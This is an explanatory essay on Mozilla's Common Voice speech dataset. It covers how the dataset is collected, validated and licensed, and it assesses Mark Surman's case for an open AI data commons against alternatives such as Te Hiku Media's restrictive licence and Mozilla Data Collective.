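# Mozilla Common Voice and Mark Surman's case for an open AI data commons

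## How Common Voice collects and publishes speech

Common Voice is a multilingual speech dataset that volunteers record and check, and that anyone may download and use for free. Mozilla, the nonprofit group behind the Firefox browser, started it in 2017. The name also refers to the website where volunteers record and check the speech. In December 2025 the main collection held 38,932 hours of speech in 289 languages, of which volunteers had validated 25,886 hours, according to Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, presents the project as a working example of communities building AI data that large companies would normally collect.

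Mozilla is a group of organisations under a nonprofit parent, Mozilla.org. They include the Mozilla Foundation, which runs Common Voice, and the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. Mozilla describes Surman's role as coordinating across the whole group and lists Nabiha Syed as the Foundation's executive director. Surman therefore speaks for the group that Common Voice belongs to, but does not run the project day to day.

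### Why speech data was scarce in 2017

Speech recognition software, which turns spoken words into text, has to be trained on recordings that have correct transcripts. The software guesses the words in a recording, then a training program compares the guess with the transcript and adjusts the software's internal numbers so that the next guess is a little closer.

*Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019), the project team's paper on the dataset, describes the design of DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser that Mozilla was building in 2017. DeepSpeech cut the sound into very short slices and, for each slice, scored every character in the alphabet plus a "blank". A transcript does not show which slice belongs to which letter, so the training method (connectionist temporal classification) adds up the probabilities of all the ways the letters could spread across the slices, then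 adjusts the model to increase that total. A volunteer project therefore needs only an audio file and a line of text for each recording, and nobody has to mark when each word begins.

The software needed many such pairs, and they were expensive. In Mozilla's launch post, *Raising Our Common Voice For The Web* (2017), Daniel Kessler wrote that students, startups and researchers could get only limited datasets, at prices "upwards of tens of thousands of dollars". *Inside the Crowdsourced Quest for Inclusive Voice AI* (Link, 2020) gives a more exact figure from Alex Klepel, formerly a partnerships lead at Mozilla, who said the Fisher set of about 2,000 hours of English cost non-members about $14,000. Membership here means membership of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes Fisher and still prices data this way. Its members get new datasets at no extra cost and older ones at reduced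 fees (LDC, 2026).

Fisher costs $7 per hour of speech, which is expensive for a student but cheap for a company. Price was probably the smaller part of the problem, because most languages had no dataset to buy and some existing datasets had restrictive terms. Ardila and colleagues point out that Babel, which has good recordings in 22 minority languages, had no open licence. The closest precedent they found was VoxForge, an open collection in 17 languages that was also built by volunteers, but it had no process for checking recordings.

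Sean White, then Mozilla's vice president of emerging technology, said in July 2017 that Mozilla started Common Voice because the largest stores of speech belonged to companies that had no reason to sell them. In The Verge's *Mozilla is crowdsourcing voice recognition to make AI work for the people*, White worried that control over speech recognition could "end up in just a few hands". Big companies could filter the data already flowing through their services, but everyone else needed another source. White called the alternative a "data commons", meaning a pool of data that many people build and share under common rules. White said people would need a reason to contribute beyond unease about privacy, and suggested that those with accents that Siri or Alexa handled badly could donate recordings to improve recognition for speakers like them.

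The Verge objected that a large company could make the same offer, or just pay people for recordings. Google was already using outside firms to pay Reddit users with accents to record samples. White conceded that Mozilla had no answer to many of these questions. Donors also get better recognition only if somebody trains a product with the data.

### From DeepSpeech to a dataset in any language

Mozilla started Common Voice because its own DeepSpeech project needed thousands of hours of good speech, Link reports. Nobody knew whether strangers would supply the recordings, so the team ran an early test on the streets of Taipei with paper mock-ups of a sentence-reading tool and a voice-driven dating app. People said they would contribute, and their motive was altruism rather than the novelty of the app.

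The site opened in English in the summer of 2017. Mozilla's launch post is dated 19 June, while Ardila and colleagues give July. The Register (2017) reported a target of 10,000 hours. By the end of November, about 20,000 people had made nearly 400,000 recordings, which totalled 500 hours, an average of four and a half seconds each. Mozilla published the recordings alongside the first version of DeepSpeech, which got 6.5% of words wrong on a standard test of clearly read English. In June 2018 the team opened the site to any language.

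### One clip, from sentence to release

Before anyone can read a sentence aloud for Common Voice, it must be shorter than 15 words and free of copyright. One example from the English collection is "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney." A sentence qualifies as free of copyright if it is already in the public domain or if its owner has released it under CC0, a Creative Commons dedication that waives copyright.

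Mozilla Foundation's *The new Common Voice Sentence Collector* explains that a volunteer can type or paste a sentence into the site, and must then name the source (or write "self") and confirm that the sentence is not under copyright. Ardila and colleagues describe a process in which software first checks for length, numerals and foreign alphabets, and then two out of three human reviewers have to approve the sentence. Some contributions are much larger, such as a whole novel donated by a German student, which yielded 11,000 sentences.

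The kidney sentence reads like an encyclopedia entry and almost certainly came from one. For languages with more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, the project extracts sentences from them in bulk, using rules that each language's volunteers write. According to Common Voice (2026), 92.9% of the sentences in the March 2026 English release came from Wikipedia.

Next, a volunteer reads the on-screen sentence into a microphone, skips it, or reports it as faulty. Common Voice asks people to use their normal voice and accent, to keep background noise down, and not to drop or change words. Other volunteers then listen to the recording and vote on whether it matches the sentence.

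The voting rule is a race to two. Ardila and colleagues state it this way: at most three people listen to a clip, and if it gets two up-votes first it is valid, while if it gets two down-votes first it is invalid. A clip with too few votes to settle the matter when a release comes round goes into a third set, which the project labels "other". For the kidney sentence the possibilities look like this:

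| Votes, in order | Where the clip goes |
|---|---|
| yes, yes | Validated; no third person hears it |
| no, no | Rejected; no third person hears it |
| yes, no, yes | Validated |
| yes, no, no | Rejected |
| yes, no | "Other", until a third person votes |
| yes | "Other", until more people vote |

A clip can receive more than three votes if several people vote on it at the same moment. According to a contributor to the project's forum thread *How does validating/ voting work, exactly?*, the script that prepares the release counts a clip with two votes for and two against as invalid, though the website keeps showing it to listeners. Ardila and colleagues also mention early voting bugs that let some clips through with odd vote counts.

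A project member wrote in another thread, *How clips validation works?*, that the two-out-of-three rule came from research on crowdsourcing. Suppose each listener misjudges 10% of clips, independently of the others. With two matching votes required, a clip ends up in the wrong set only if two listeners err, so the error rate falls from 10% for a single vote to 2.8% (3p² − 2p³, with p = 0.1). Most clips need only two votes, so the average is 2.18 votes per clip rather than 3.

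A second vote helps most when listeners make mistakes independently. If they share a difficulty, such as an accent that none of them knows well, they will tend to make the same mistake and the second vote adds little. Zion Mengesha, a Stanford researcher who had studied how commercial recognisers fail Black speakers, told Link that the people validating clips need to be as diverse as the people recording them. Common Voice tells volunteers not to reject a clip because the accent differs from their own, and to approve anything they can hear and understand. That is sensible advice, but whether a clip is approved still depends on what a given listener can understand.

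Of the 2.57 million English clips in the March 2026 release, 73.1% were in the validated set, 12.1% in the rejected set and 14.9% in "other", according to Common Voice. The project publishes all of them with their votes, so developers can apply a stricter standard.

Common Voice also divides validated clips into a training set, a development set for tuning, and a test set for measuring the finished software. No speaker appears in more than one set, because a recogniser that had already learned from a voice would score misleadingly well on it. The project also leaves repeat readings of the same sentence out of all three sets, which is presumably the main reason only 62.8% of validated English clips are in any of them.

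Ardila and colleagues sized the test set for 99% confidence with a 1% margin of error. For a very large population, the usual formula gives n₀ = 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 16,641 clips. Correcting for a training set of N clips reduces this to n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N). The English release has 1,147,812 training clips, which gives 16,403, the number of clips in the English test set.

### How a language joins

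Before Common Voice adds a language, someone has to request it. Volunteers then translate the website using Pontoon, a Mozilla tool, and collect sentences for people to read. They collect new sentences for each language because translating a common list would take too long. To decide what counts as one language, Common Voice suggests asking whether speakers can mostly understand one another if they try. Since 2022, it has also let communities label variants within a language.

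In 2019 every language needed a translated site and 5,000 sentences. That is a lot of work for a small community with little published text, and the project has since lowered the requirements. Volunteers now need to translate only the 300 or so pieces of text on the pages where people contribute, down from 824, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice localisation overhaul*. The sentence requirement is now 750 for a low-resource language (one with little recorded or written data for training AI), 2,000 for a moderately resourced one and 5,000 for a well-resourced one.

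The Foundation attributes the change to how people now build speech recognisers. When Common Voice began, the industry's rule of thumb was that a robust system needed around 5,000 hours of speech. Many communities now take a model that someone else has trained on many languages and adapt it to their own, so they may be aiming for only 20 or 50 hours.

### What the files contain, and what CC0 allows

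Each clip comes with its sentence, its vote counts and a scrambled speaker ID, so users can tell when two clips have the same speaker without learning the speaker's name. Contributors can add their age, gender and accent, but most do not. In the English release, only 21.9% of speakers gave a gender and 23.2% an age. These speakers recorded more than 60% of the clips, so the most active contributors seem more likely to give these details. Developers can use the labels to check whether a speech recogniser does worse for, say, older or Scottish speakers, but only among people who chose to describe themselves.

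Mozilla publishes the recordings under CC0 as well. Anyone, from a university to Amazon, may copy them, alter them or use them to train a commercial product without paying, asking permission or giving credit. Because of CC0, Common Voice can't include text still under copyright unless the owner signs a waiver. Its *Community Playbook* provides a form for this.

On its download page at Mozilla Data Collective, the platform that now distributes the dataset, Common Voice forbids users from trying to identify speakers and from re-hosting or re-sharing the files. The dataset's CC0 licence on its own would permit re-sharing, so that ban seems to rest on the terms users accept when downloading, not on copyright.

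### Scripted and Spontaneous Speech

The process described so far is for Scripted Speech, in which people read sentences aloud. A major advantage of reading is that the transcript exists before the recording. Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice navbar changes and spontaneous speech* describes the drawbacks. Copyright-free text tends to be old, and many languages have little of it. People also read differently from how they talk, so software trained only on read speech may handle hesitations and slang poorly.

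In the second collection, Spontaneous Speech, the recording comes before the text. A volunteer responds in their own words to a prompt, such as a request to describe a visit to a lake. Another volunteer types out the answer, and others check and correct the transcription. The Foundation tried this in 11 languages in the summer of 2024 and publishes the results as a separate dataset, also under CC0. This method should suit languages that people speak but seldom write, as well as speakers who mix two languages in one sentence.

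Spontaneous speech takes volunteers more work than read speech. Voting on a read clip takes a few seconds, whereas transcribing a spoken answer takes minutes. In the English release of March 2026, volunteers had yet to transcribe 69% of the clips, according to Common Voice (2026). Quality is also harder to check. Of the five sample answers in the documentation for that release, one is silence and two are questions, apparently from people who read the prompt aloud instead of answering it. A volunteer who downloaded the English set complained in the forum thread *SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset* that many of the clips were in other languages and that the guidelines were unclear about what to do with them. Some volunteers, including this one, reported such clips, while others handled them differently.

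## Mark Surman's argument for an open data commons

Surman's most direct remark about Common Voice dates from 2021, when the chip maker Nvidia put $1.5 million into the project and Mozilla moved it into the Mozilla Foundation, which Surman then ran. In Mozilla's announcement he said that "people, not profit-making companies, are the right guardians" of language in digital life. The fuller argument runs through white papers, blog posts and interviews from 2020 to 2026, and goes roughly like this:

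1. A few companies control the data behind AI.
2. The market neglects many languages.
3. People will donate data to a project they trust.
4. Shared data lets others build AI, inspect it and compete with the large companies.

Surman often makes arguments about corporate control and the benefits of sharing, and sometimes about languages. The evidence that people will donate data comes mostly from Mozilla's staff.

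### The case, step by step

In *Building New Tech and Products*, a chapter of the Mozilla Foundation's 2020 white paper on trustworthy AI, Becca Ricks and Surman write that only a handful of companies have access to training data, which they call a major barrier to innovation. Surman (2023) explained why the problem might get worse in *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate. Private data gives companies an edge in the race to build large models, so they have more reason to collect it. In its 2021 announcement, Mozilla made the narrower claim that a few companies hold most of the voice data, but Surman's quoted words don't include it.

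Surman's clearest statement on languages is in *Rewiring Mozilla*, a strategy post he wrote for Mozilla's blog in November 2025. He wrote that for people whose first language is not a major internet language like English or Chinese, better AI might mean AI that handles the nuances of their own language. He wanted Mozilla to work with communities on technology that the market won't build for them. He doesn't explain in the post why the market won't, but the likely reason is that recording and checking a thousand hours of speech costs money in any language, while a company's return depends on how many speakers there are and what they can spend.

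Surman, Bdeir and colleagues note in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (2024) that developers train AI on material from the internet, and that nearly 2.6 billion people are not online. Even a company that wanted to serve everyone, regardless of profit, would find little material to collect in some languages.

In Mozilla's early tests of paper mock-ups, most people said they would donate recordings of their voices. According to the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, the team had assumed people would need an ulterior motive, but people wanted to know more about why the recordings were needed. Saying yes to a researcher is easy, so it matters more that people went on to donate. The Mozilla Foundation counted 750,000 contributors in its project summary for the Paris Peace Forum, *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025).

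That summary also makes a moral case for donation. The Foundation contrasts it with scraping the internet without consent, and with outsourcing data work to low-paid workers and selling the results at large margins. The contrast over consent is fair, but the one over pay is awkward because Common Voice volunteers earn nothing and CC0 lets any company sell what it builds from their recordings.

Ricks and Surman write that data commons "chip away at that power" by opening training data to anyone who wants it. In the Senate submission, Surman added that open source gives start-ups building blocks and keeps companies from being locked in to dominant suppliers, especially when governments also enforce strong competition rules.

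Large companies can use a commons too. Suppose a company has 10,000 private hours of speech in some language and a commons offers 1,000. A start-up with no data would then have 1,000 hours and the company 11,000, so the gap would still be 10,000. The start-up would probably still gain more, because the first thousand hours usually improve a speech recogniser far more than the eleventh thousand. If the company had no data in the language, both would start with the same 1,000 hours. Sharing therefore helps most in languages that companies have neglected, and Surman's case is stronger there than as a general answer to monopoly.

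### From data commons to "public AI"

Ricks and Surman presented the data commons in 2020 as one of several ways to shift power over data:

- An information fiduciary is a platform that holds people's data and has a duty to handle it with care in their interest.
- A data trust is an independent body that stores the data and negotiates with companies, and it owes loyalty only to its members.
- A data cooperative pools its members' data for their benefit, and the members often own and run it.
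- A data commons is open to anyone, typically with a high degree of community ownership and leadership.

Common Voice was their example of a commons. A trust or a cooperative can bargain with companies on its members' behalf, but Common Voice has nothing to bargain with once it has given the data to everyone.

In the conclusion of their Mozilla Foundation white paper, Ricks and Surman list the "Common Voice data commons" among the building blocks that Mozilla itself would develop. They thought new models of data governance could bring about as much change in the next 25 years as open source software had in the last 25. If these models could work at scale, users and small developers would be on a much more level footing with big tech companies.

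By February 2024, Surman and colleagues were more guarded. They credited Common Voice with more than 100 language datasets, many of them for local languages that big tech companies did not support. But they conceded that openness doesn't automatically make AI trustworthy and that corporations can capture open source work for their own ends. Computing power was another obstacle, since a single graphics chip could cost $30,000 and training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of them. Free data doesn't reduce that cost, although speech recognisers generally need much less computing than the largest language models.

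The 2024 report is also vague about where Common Voice fits. Its list of next steps includes the dataset among the "models" meant to bring open source generative AI into the mainstream. Common Voice is not a model, and speech recognition is not what people usually mean by generative AI. Perhaps the authors were fitting an older project into a strategy that had come to centre on chatbots.

Surman and his co-authors gave Common Voice a clearer role in *Creating a public counterpoint for AI*, which Mozilla published in September 2024. They compared AI to transport, post and broadcasting, where public services run alongside private ones. They argued that private companies often lead innovation, while public alternatives widen access and put pressure on those companies to improve. Mozilla would supply public data by "doubling down" on Common Voice. The Decoder reported the same commitment when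 it covered the accompanying paper, *Public AI*, by Marda, Sun and Surman (2024).

If Common Voice is like a public service, it can be worthwhile without being the most widely used option, just as a bus service can be worth having even if most people drive. Surman accepted a similar point in a January 2024 MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, when co-host Sam Ransbotham suggested that smaller open models could be valuable without dominating the market. In the September post, however, Surman calls for a whole parallel ecosystem big enough to be a "meaningful counterweight" to private AI. He puts nonprofit labs' combined spending on open source AI at nearly $1 billion, compared with hundreds of billions in the private sector.

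In *Rewiring Mozilla*, Surman mentions Common Voice only briefly, when he gives Mozilla Data Collective, "home to Common Voice", as his example of public interest AI. The same month, in Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age*, he described a new social enterprise as a sort of Wikipedia for ethical training data, where communities own and share their datasets. The comparison suits Common Voice better than the Data Collective. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text under a standard open licence, whereas communities on the Data Collective can set their own terms and sell their data, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025). Surman's leading example of community data had changed from Common Voice, which is free to all, to a platform where only some data is free.

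### Openness, safety and accountability

Surman also wants open data so that people can find out why an AI system went wrong. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era* (2025), he said that accountability requires systems transparent enough to diagnose. His Senate submission gives the example of a company that adapts a leading lab's model into a mental health chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. Either the lab or the company could be at fault, and Surman argued that open models, code and data make it easier for outsiders to study such systems and work out who is responsible.

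He also made the point about data in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (February 2025). Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek have public weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but their training data is not public. Surman compared them to a street hot dog, which buyers can recognise without knowing what is in it. His standard for open source AI was that someone else could retrain the model on the same data, and he said models from the Allen Institute for AI met it.

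Common Voice does well by this standard. If a recogniser trained only on Common Voice makes many mistakes with Scottish speakers, a researcher can count the clips labelled as Scottish, listen to them, and check whether volunteers rejected an unusual number. If a company has trained its recogniser on private recordings, the researcher can still measure the mistakes but can't search the data for a cause.

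This works only if developers disclose what they trained on, and CC0 does not require them to. A company can mix Common Voice with its own recordings and sell a closed product. Even buyers who know the product used Common Voice can't tell from that what other data went into it.

Surman's more recent work has better terms for such cases. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (August 2026), he summarised a framework that he and others had developed after a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts. They treat openness as a gradient and assess each part of a system separately, including data, code, weights and documentation. They could therefore describe a speech recogniser as having open data and closed weights. They also argue that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the risk depends on where people deploy it and with what safeguards.

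That position is more careful than the one he had taken seven weeks earlier in *Mozilla President*, an opinion article for Fortune, where he wrote that the transparency of open source AI is what can make it safe and accountable by design (Surman, 2026). The August version is easier to defend. It implies that an open speech dataset lets people inspect one part of a system, which helps them find bias but leaves most questions about safety unanswered.

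In the Innovator interview, Surman said that countries want models trained on local data in local languages, but that this is "late stage finetuning", meaning further training of an existing model. He was talking about national AI projects rather than speech recognition, but the idea also helps the case for Common Voice. It fits the way many Common Voice communities now work, and it means they don't have to match a large company's data to make something useful.

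They depend on whoever built the underlying model. Surman's answer was that countries outside the US and China should pool their money to build shared infrastructure, which voice donors can't build themselves. Otherwise, he argued, those countries would end up as "branch plants" of American and Chinese companies.

### How much of the argument rests on Common Voice

Surman tends to mention Common Voice when he describes Mozilla's own programmes, but not when he argues for open AI to a wider audience. The Senate submission uses Firefox as its example of open source creating competition. The Fortune article cites an estimate that open source technology has created over $8.8 trillion in value for the firms that use it, and refers to datasets that reflect local needs without naming one. The August 2026 post does not mention Common Voice either, although it lists data first among the parts of an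 AI system.

Others at Mozilla have given Common Voice more prominence. Bdeir's *Shaping AI we can trust*, an overview of Mozilla's AI strategy, called it one of Mozilla's biggest initiatives. Surman's official biography on Mozilla's site lists it among the projects he launched as head of the Foundation, although the Foundation did not take over the project until four years after it began.

Surman's argument relies much more on Firefox. In *Rewiring Mozilla*, he recalls that it helped cut Internet Explorer's share of the browser market from 95% to 55% in a few years. The browser's success is weak evidence that a data commons would have a similar effect, because Firefox was a finished product that anyone could install, while a speech dataset reaches most people only after a developer uses it to build something for them.

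Surman told The Innovator that the barrier to adopting open source AI was ease of use, not a lack of open components. That may be true for a business choosing among English language models, but a language with no open recordings is missing the data. Common Voice adds most to his case for an open data commons in languages like these.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Surman and Mozilla use Common Voice to argue that volunteers can build such a dataset, that it can counter the data held by companies, and that communities govern it. Showing that one of these claims is true does little to support the others.

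Volunteers have built a large multilingual speech dataset, which Ricks and Surman could already cite in 2020 as an existing data commons. Its overall size does not mean that every language has enough speech to be useful, or that the project can keep paying its costs.

Whether the dataset counters corporate data depends on how people use it. Good evidence would be a product or research that its makers could not have produced without the dataset, ideally in a language that large companies had ignored. The number of donated hours is not enough evidence, since companies may use the same recordings.

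Community governance is the hardest claim to reconcile with how Common Voice works. Volunteers have real influence over how the dataset is made. But the word "guardians", which Surman used in 2021, suggests some power over what happens to it afterwards, and CC0 gives that up. *Owners, not renters*, a Mozilla strategy post from January 2026, argues that communities who create valuable data deserve a say in its use and a share of the value, but a CC0 release guarantees them neither.

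## Who should control donated speech data

People who record clips for Common Voice receive no pay or credit, and anyone can use their recordings, including the large companies that Surman wants the project to counter. Speakers can't revoke this permission later, because a CC0 dedication is permanent.

Some people who work on low-resource languages want different terms. Mozilla Foundation quoted two of them in November 2025, when it launched Mozilla Data Collective, its platform for sharing datasets. Emmanuel Ngué Um, a Basaa speaker at a university in Cameroon, welcomed what AI could do for African languages but asked for "fair collaboration between those who provide data and those who build services". Meesum Alam, a Saraiki speaker who researches the languages of Pakistan, said communities like his had been "treated as data sources, not stakeholders". Mozilla chose these quotes to promote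 a new product, so they are weak evidence of how many contributors agree.

The money at stake may be small. At the Fisher dataset's rate of about $7 per hour, a company would pay about $181,000 for all 25,886 validated hours in Common Voice, or 24 cents for each of the 750,000 contributors. Recordings in a language with no other data might sell for much more, and volunteers also translate the site and check each other's clips. But ten buyers at the Fisher rate would still bring in only $2.40 per person, so the stronger complaint is probably about control.

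Control is also hard to recover once clips have been released. Mozilla can leave a speaker's clips out of the next release, but it can't delete every downloaded copy of an earlier one or remove the clips' influence from models already trained on them. *A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez et al., 2025) names Common Voice among the resources that raise this problem. It proposes a process for individuals or communities to request removal, and a framework to help hosts decide when to agree.

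### Te Hiku Media's reasons for a restrictive licence

The best-known alternative to CC0 comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. Like Common Voice, it asked people to read phrases aloud, in this case in te reo Māori, the Māori language. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser.

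Te Hiku's volunteers averaged about seven minutes of recordings each, while Common Voice's first 20,000 contributors averaged a minute and a half over several months. The licence may not explain the difference, because Te Hiku was a local broadcaster asking for help with a language its audience cared about. Still, Te Hiku's promise to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori people didn't put volunteers off.

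Large technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data, and Te Hiku refused. In *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, Gazibara quotes Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, explaining the refusal. He said that the colonisers had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation and that companies now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

This is an argument for data sovereignty, the claim that a community should decide who may use data about it or made by it, and on what terms. Te Hiku's article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* ties data sovereignty to Māori self-determination and to *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The broadcaster's Kaitiakitanga License puts the idea into practice. In a 2022 conference talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku said the license should build Māori capability and return benefits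 to the community the data came from. The license also prohibits using the data for surveillance, discrimination or persecution.

When people record themselves in Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes guardian of any data they share and may use it only in ways that fit the licence's values and help the language. But when an organisation uploads a recording to Kaituhi, a transcription tool, the organisation remains its guardian. Te Hiku Media's published licence bars users from using Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. That rule keeps out large companies, but it would also stop a Māori start-up that wanted to compete with Te Hiku. A restrictive licence has to name a person or body to decide what is allowed, and they may not represent everyone who uses the language.

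The licence also can't protect Māori speech that companies find elsewhere. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* points readers to its critique of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, as "another case study in Colonisation". OpenAI trained the original version on about 680,000 hours of audio. Even if Te Hiku withholds its 300 carefully labelled hours, a company can still train on Māori broadcasts that are already online.

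Mozilla now promotes Te Hiku's approach. In the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian gives as his first example the Māori models and the licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. His point was that the community owns what it built, which is a different virtue from letting everyone use it. The example is an odd choice for a report on open source, because the standard ten-point open source definition, which the report also lists, rules out discrimination against groups of people or fields of endeavour, and Te Hiku's licence is meant to discriminate in both ways.

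### The case for CC0

The main argument for CC0 is that small developers need data they can use without paying for it or hiring a lawyer. *Mozilla Releases the Common Voice 2.0 Dataset*, a post by the open-source voice assistant project Mycroft, welcomed the 2019 release of almost 1,400 hours of speech in 18 languages and singled out the public domain licence. Mozilla makes the same case in its entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry, *Mozilla Common Voice dataset*, where it credits open access with letting a wide range of organisations build speech recognition for free.

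A large company can pay for a licence or make its own speech recordings, but a student usually can't do either. Charging for donated speech data or requiring a permission form may therefore exclude the student while barely slowing the company down.

Restrictions also make datasets hard to combine. In April 2026, Mozilla Data Collective's home page listed a Chuvash speech dataset under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, and a Saraiki one under a licence that forbids it. Both licences require anyone who adapts the data to share the result on the same terms, so a developer couldn't edit the two into a single dataset and publish it without breaching one of them. This problem would not arise with two CC0 datasets.

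Getting permission also takes time, and owners can refuse. Suppose a researcher wants data in 20 languages, and each language's owner independently approves 90% of requests. The chance of getting all 20 is 12% (0.9²⁰). The researcher would get 18 on average, which is enough for many projects, but speakers of the other two languages would miss out.

How much a community loses by restricting its data depends on who would otherwise have used it. Te Hiku had the engineers to build a recogniser itself. A community with 20 hours of recordings and no engineers may need an outsider, and if only Google is interested, refusing Google could leave the community without a recogniser. But if Surman is right that the market neglects such languages, a community loses little by refusing large companies, because they wouldn't have used the data anyway. It would lose more by excluding researchers and small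 developers who might have used it, so a good restrictive licence would need to give them cheap access.

### How Mozilla Data Collective works

Mozilla Data Collective is Mozilla's attempt to offer both approaches. It opened in September 2025, and by May 2026 it had become a separate British company with more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, according to Mozilla Foundation (2026). Sharing a dataset goes like this:

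1. The owner uploads it and confirms that they have the necessary rights and the consent of anyone whose personal data is in it.
2. The owner chooses a licence. It can be fully open, or it can limit use by purpose, such as education or research, or by place. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported that owners could also set a price.
3. A developer creates an account and accepts both the platform's terms and the owner's licence. The owner may ask for the developer's name, affiliation and contact details, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy*.
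4. If the owner has turned on Request to Access, a feature introduced in May 2026, the download stays locked until the owner approves that developer.
5. If there is a price, the owner keeps all of it and the developer pays the platform another 5% on top.

Step 5 was delayed. Mozilla advertised the 5% fee at the November 2025 launch, but Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), updated two weeks later, stated that the platform did not yet handle payments. Pangeanic, one of the first companies to sell data on the platform, reports that paid datasets became publicly available to verified organisations on 30 July 2026.

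A cooperative of 200 speakers who each recorded half an hour would have 100 hours of speech. If it priced the dataset at $2,000, a company would pay $2,100 for a licence, with $2,000 going to the cooperative and $100 to the platform. An equal split would give each speaker $10, or $20 per hour of speech. At Fisher's rate of $7 per hour, the same sale would bring in $700 for the cooperative, or $3.50 per speaker, and $35 for the platform.

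The speakers get that money only because they own the cooperative. If a university or a data vendor had recorded them, it would own the dataset and receive the $2,000. The owner terms require fair treatment of contributors but don't set a share of sales for them.

Owners also have to enforce their own licences. Mozilla may cut off a developer who breaks one, but under the November 2025 terms it has no duty to monitor developers or take action for the owner. A small language association might therefore have to sue a large company alone. The terms also give Mozilla exclusive hosting rights unless the owner opts out, and let it change or close the platform without notice. Owners have more control than under CC0, mostly over who gets the data in the first place.

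### Why Mozilla changed course

E.M. Lewis-Jong, who directed Common Voice before founding the Data Collective, attributes the change to generative AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026), communities that had given data enthusiastically began to ask who benefited when a few secretive AI companies absorbed open datasets. Some still preferred fully open licences, while others wanted more transparency, control or payment.

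That is plausible, but Lewis-Jong runs the company that sells the alternative, and colleagues stress other reasons. The Common Voice team said in a 2025 forum post, *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025*, that contributors often asked for somewhere to host datasets they had collected outside Common Voice. Kathy Reid, the Data Collective's head of AI and machine learning, told State Library Victoria that some of the strongest interest in selling data came from libraries, museums and other cultural institutions short of money. These institutions' interests differ from those of volunteers who donate recordings.

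Common Voice has also started to pay some contributors. The same forum post announced a programme through which people can apply for honoraria to help collect data and reach speakers of their language. This pays organisers for work that Common Voice badly needs, but it doesn't pay people for donating their voices, so it answers only part of the free-labour objection.

### What changed for Common Voice itself

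In the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* webinar, speakers from the Data Collective described Common Voice as continuing "unchanged" under its CC0 licence, with the new platform there for communities that wanted something else. The licence is the same, but people now have to get the data in a different way.

Common Voice moved its new releases to Mozilla Data Collective in September 2025, starting with version 23, as its *September dataset release* (2025) announced. In October, the platform became the only official source. Mozilla removed its copies from Hugging Face, where many AI developers get their data, and left a notice in their place. Developers now need an account on the platform and must agree to its terms. Researchers who need a particular version can ask the Mozilla Foundation for it.

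That makes some older research harder to repeat. The emptied Mozilla Foundation page for version 13 still links to models that developers trained on that version. Surman's test of open source AI was whether people could retrain a model on the same data. To do that with these models, they may now have to email Mozilla for the data or find someone who kept a copy.

Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) are hard to reconcile with CC0. The main text forbids hosting a dataset elsewhere unless the dataset's licence expressly allows it, which CC0 arguably does. But an appendix that applies in addition to every licence bans redistribution without exception. It also forbids any "objectionable" use, while CC0 permits use for any purpose.

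In law the two can probably coexist, because the terms are a contract, which generally binds only the people who accept it. The result depends on where a developer got the files:

- A developer who downloads a new release from the platform and reposts it breaks the terms, and Mozilla can close the account.
- Someone who then copies the reposted files has accepted no terms, and CC0 lets them use, sell or repost the data.
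- A researcher who saved a version from Hugging Face in 2023 can repost that version too.

The conditions therefore do little to stop a determined company, but they create extra work for ordinary users. They also exclude anyone under 18, so a school student can't open an account to download public domain recordings.

Mozilla had reasons for wanting them. Its entry with the Digital Public Goods Alliance mentions keeping a list of downloaders to support the right to be forgotten, and reducing the number of stray copies. If a speaker asks Mozilla to delete a recording, Mozilla can now contact the people who downloaded it. This helps speakers who want to withdraw, but it doesn't reach copies made before the move. The terms require users to follow data protection law but contain no specific duty to delete clips on request.

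### Is Common Voice community-governed?

SiliconANGLE's article credits Common Voice with showing that people will contribute when they have a voice in how the project is governed. Language communities do make many decisions, but Mozilla makes most of those that apply to every language:

| Language communities decide | Mozilla decides |
|---|---|
| Whether to request a language and translate the site | How many sentences a language needs before it can start |
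| Which sentences people read | That sentences and recordings must be CC0 |
| Which variants of the language to label | How the platform stores languages, variants and scripts |
| Which clips pass, by voting | How many votes a clip needs |
| What goes in the datasheet describing their data | Where people can download it, and on what terms |
| How to find and organise volunteers | Staffing, budgets and who receives honoraria |

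Communities can influence the right-hand column. Uyghur speakers write their language in more than one script, and Reid said Mozilla changed the platform to accept recordings with text in several scripts instead of picking one. A grassroots campaign by Pashto speakers also took their language to third place by amount of data in two or three months. Mozilla's tiny team could hardly have run that campaign itself.

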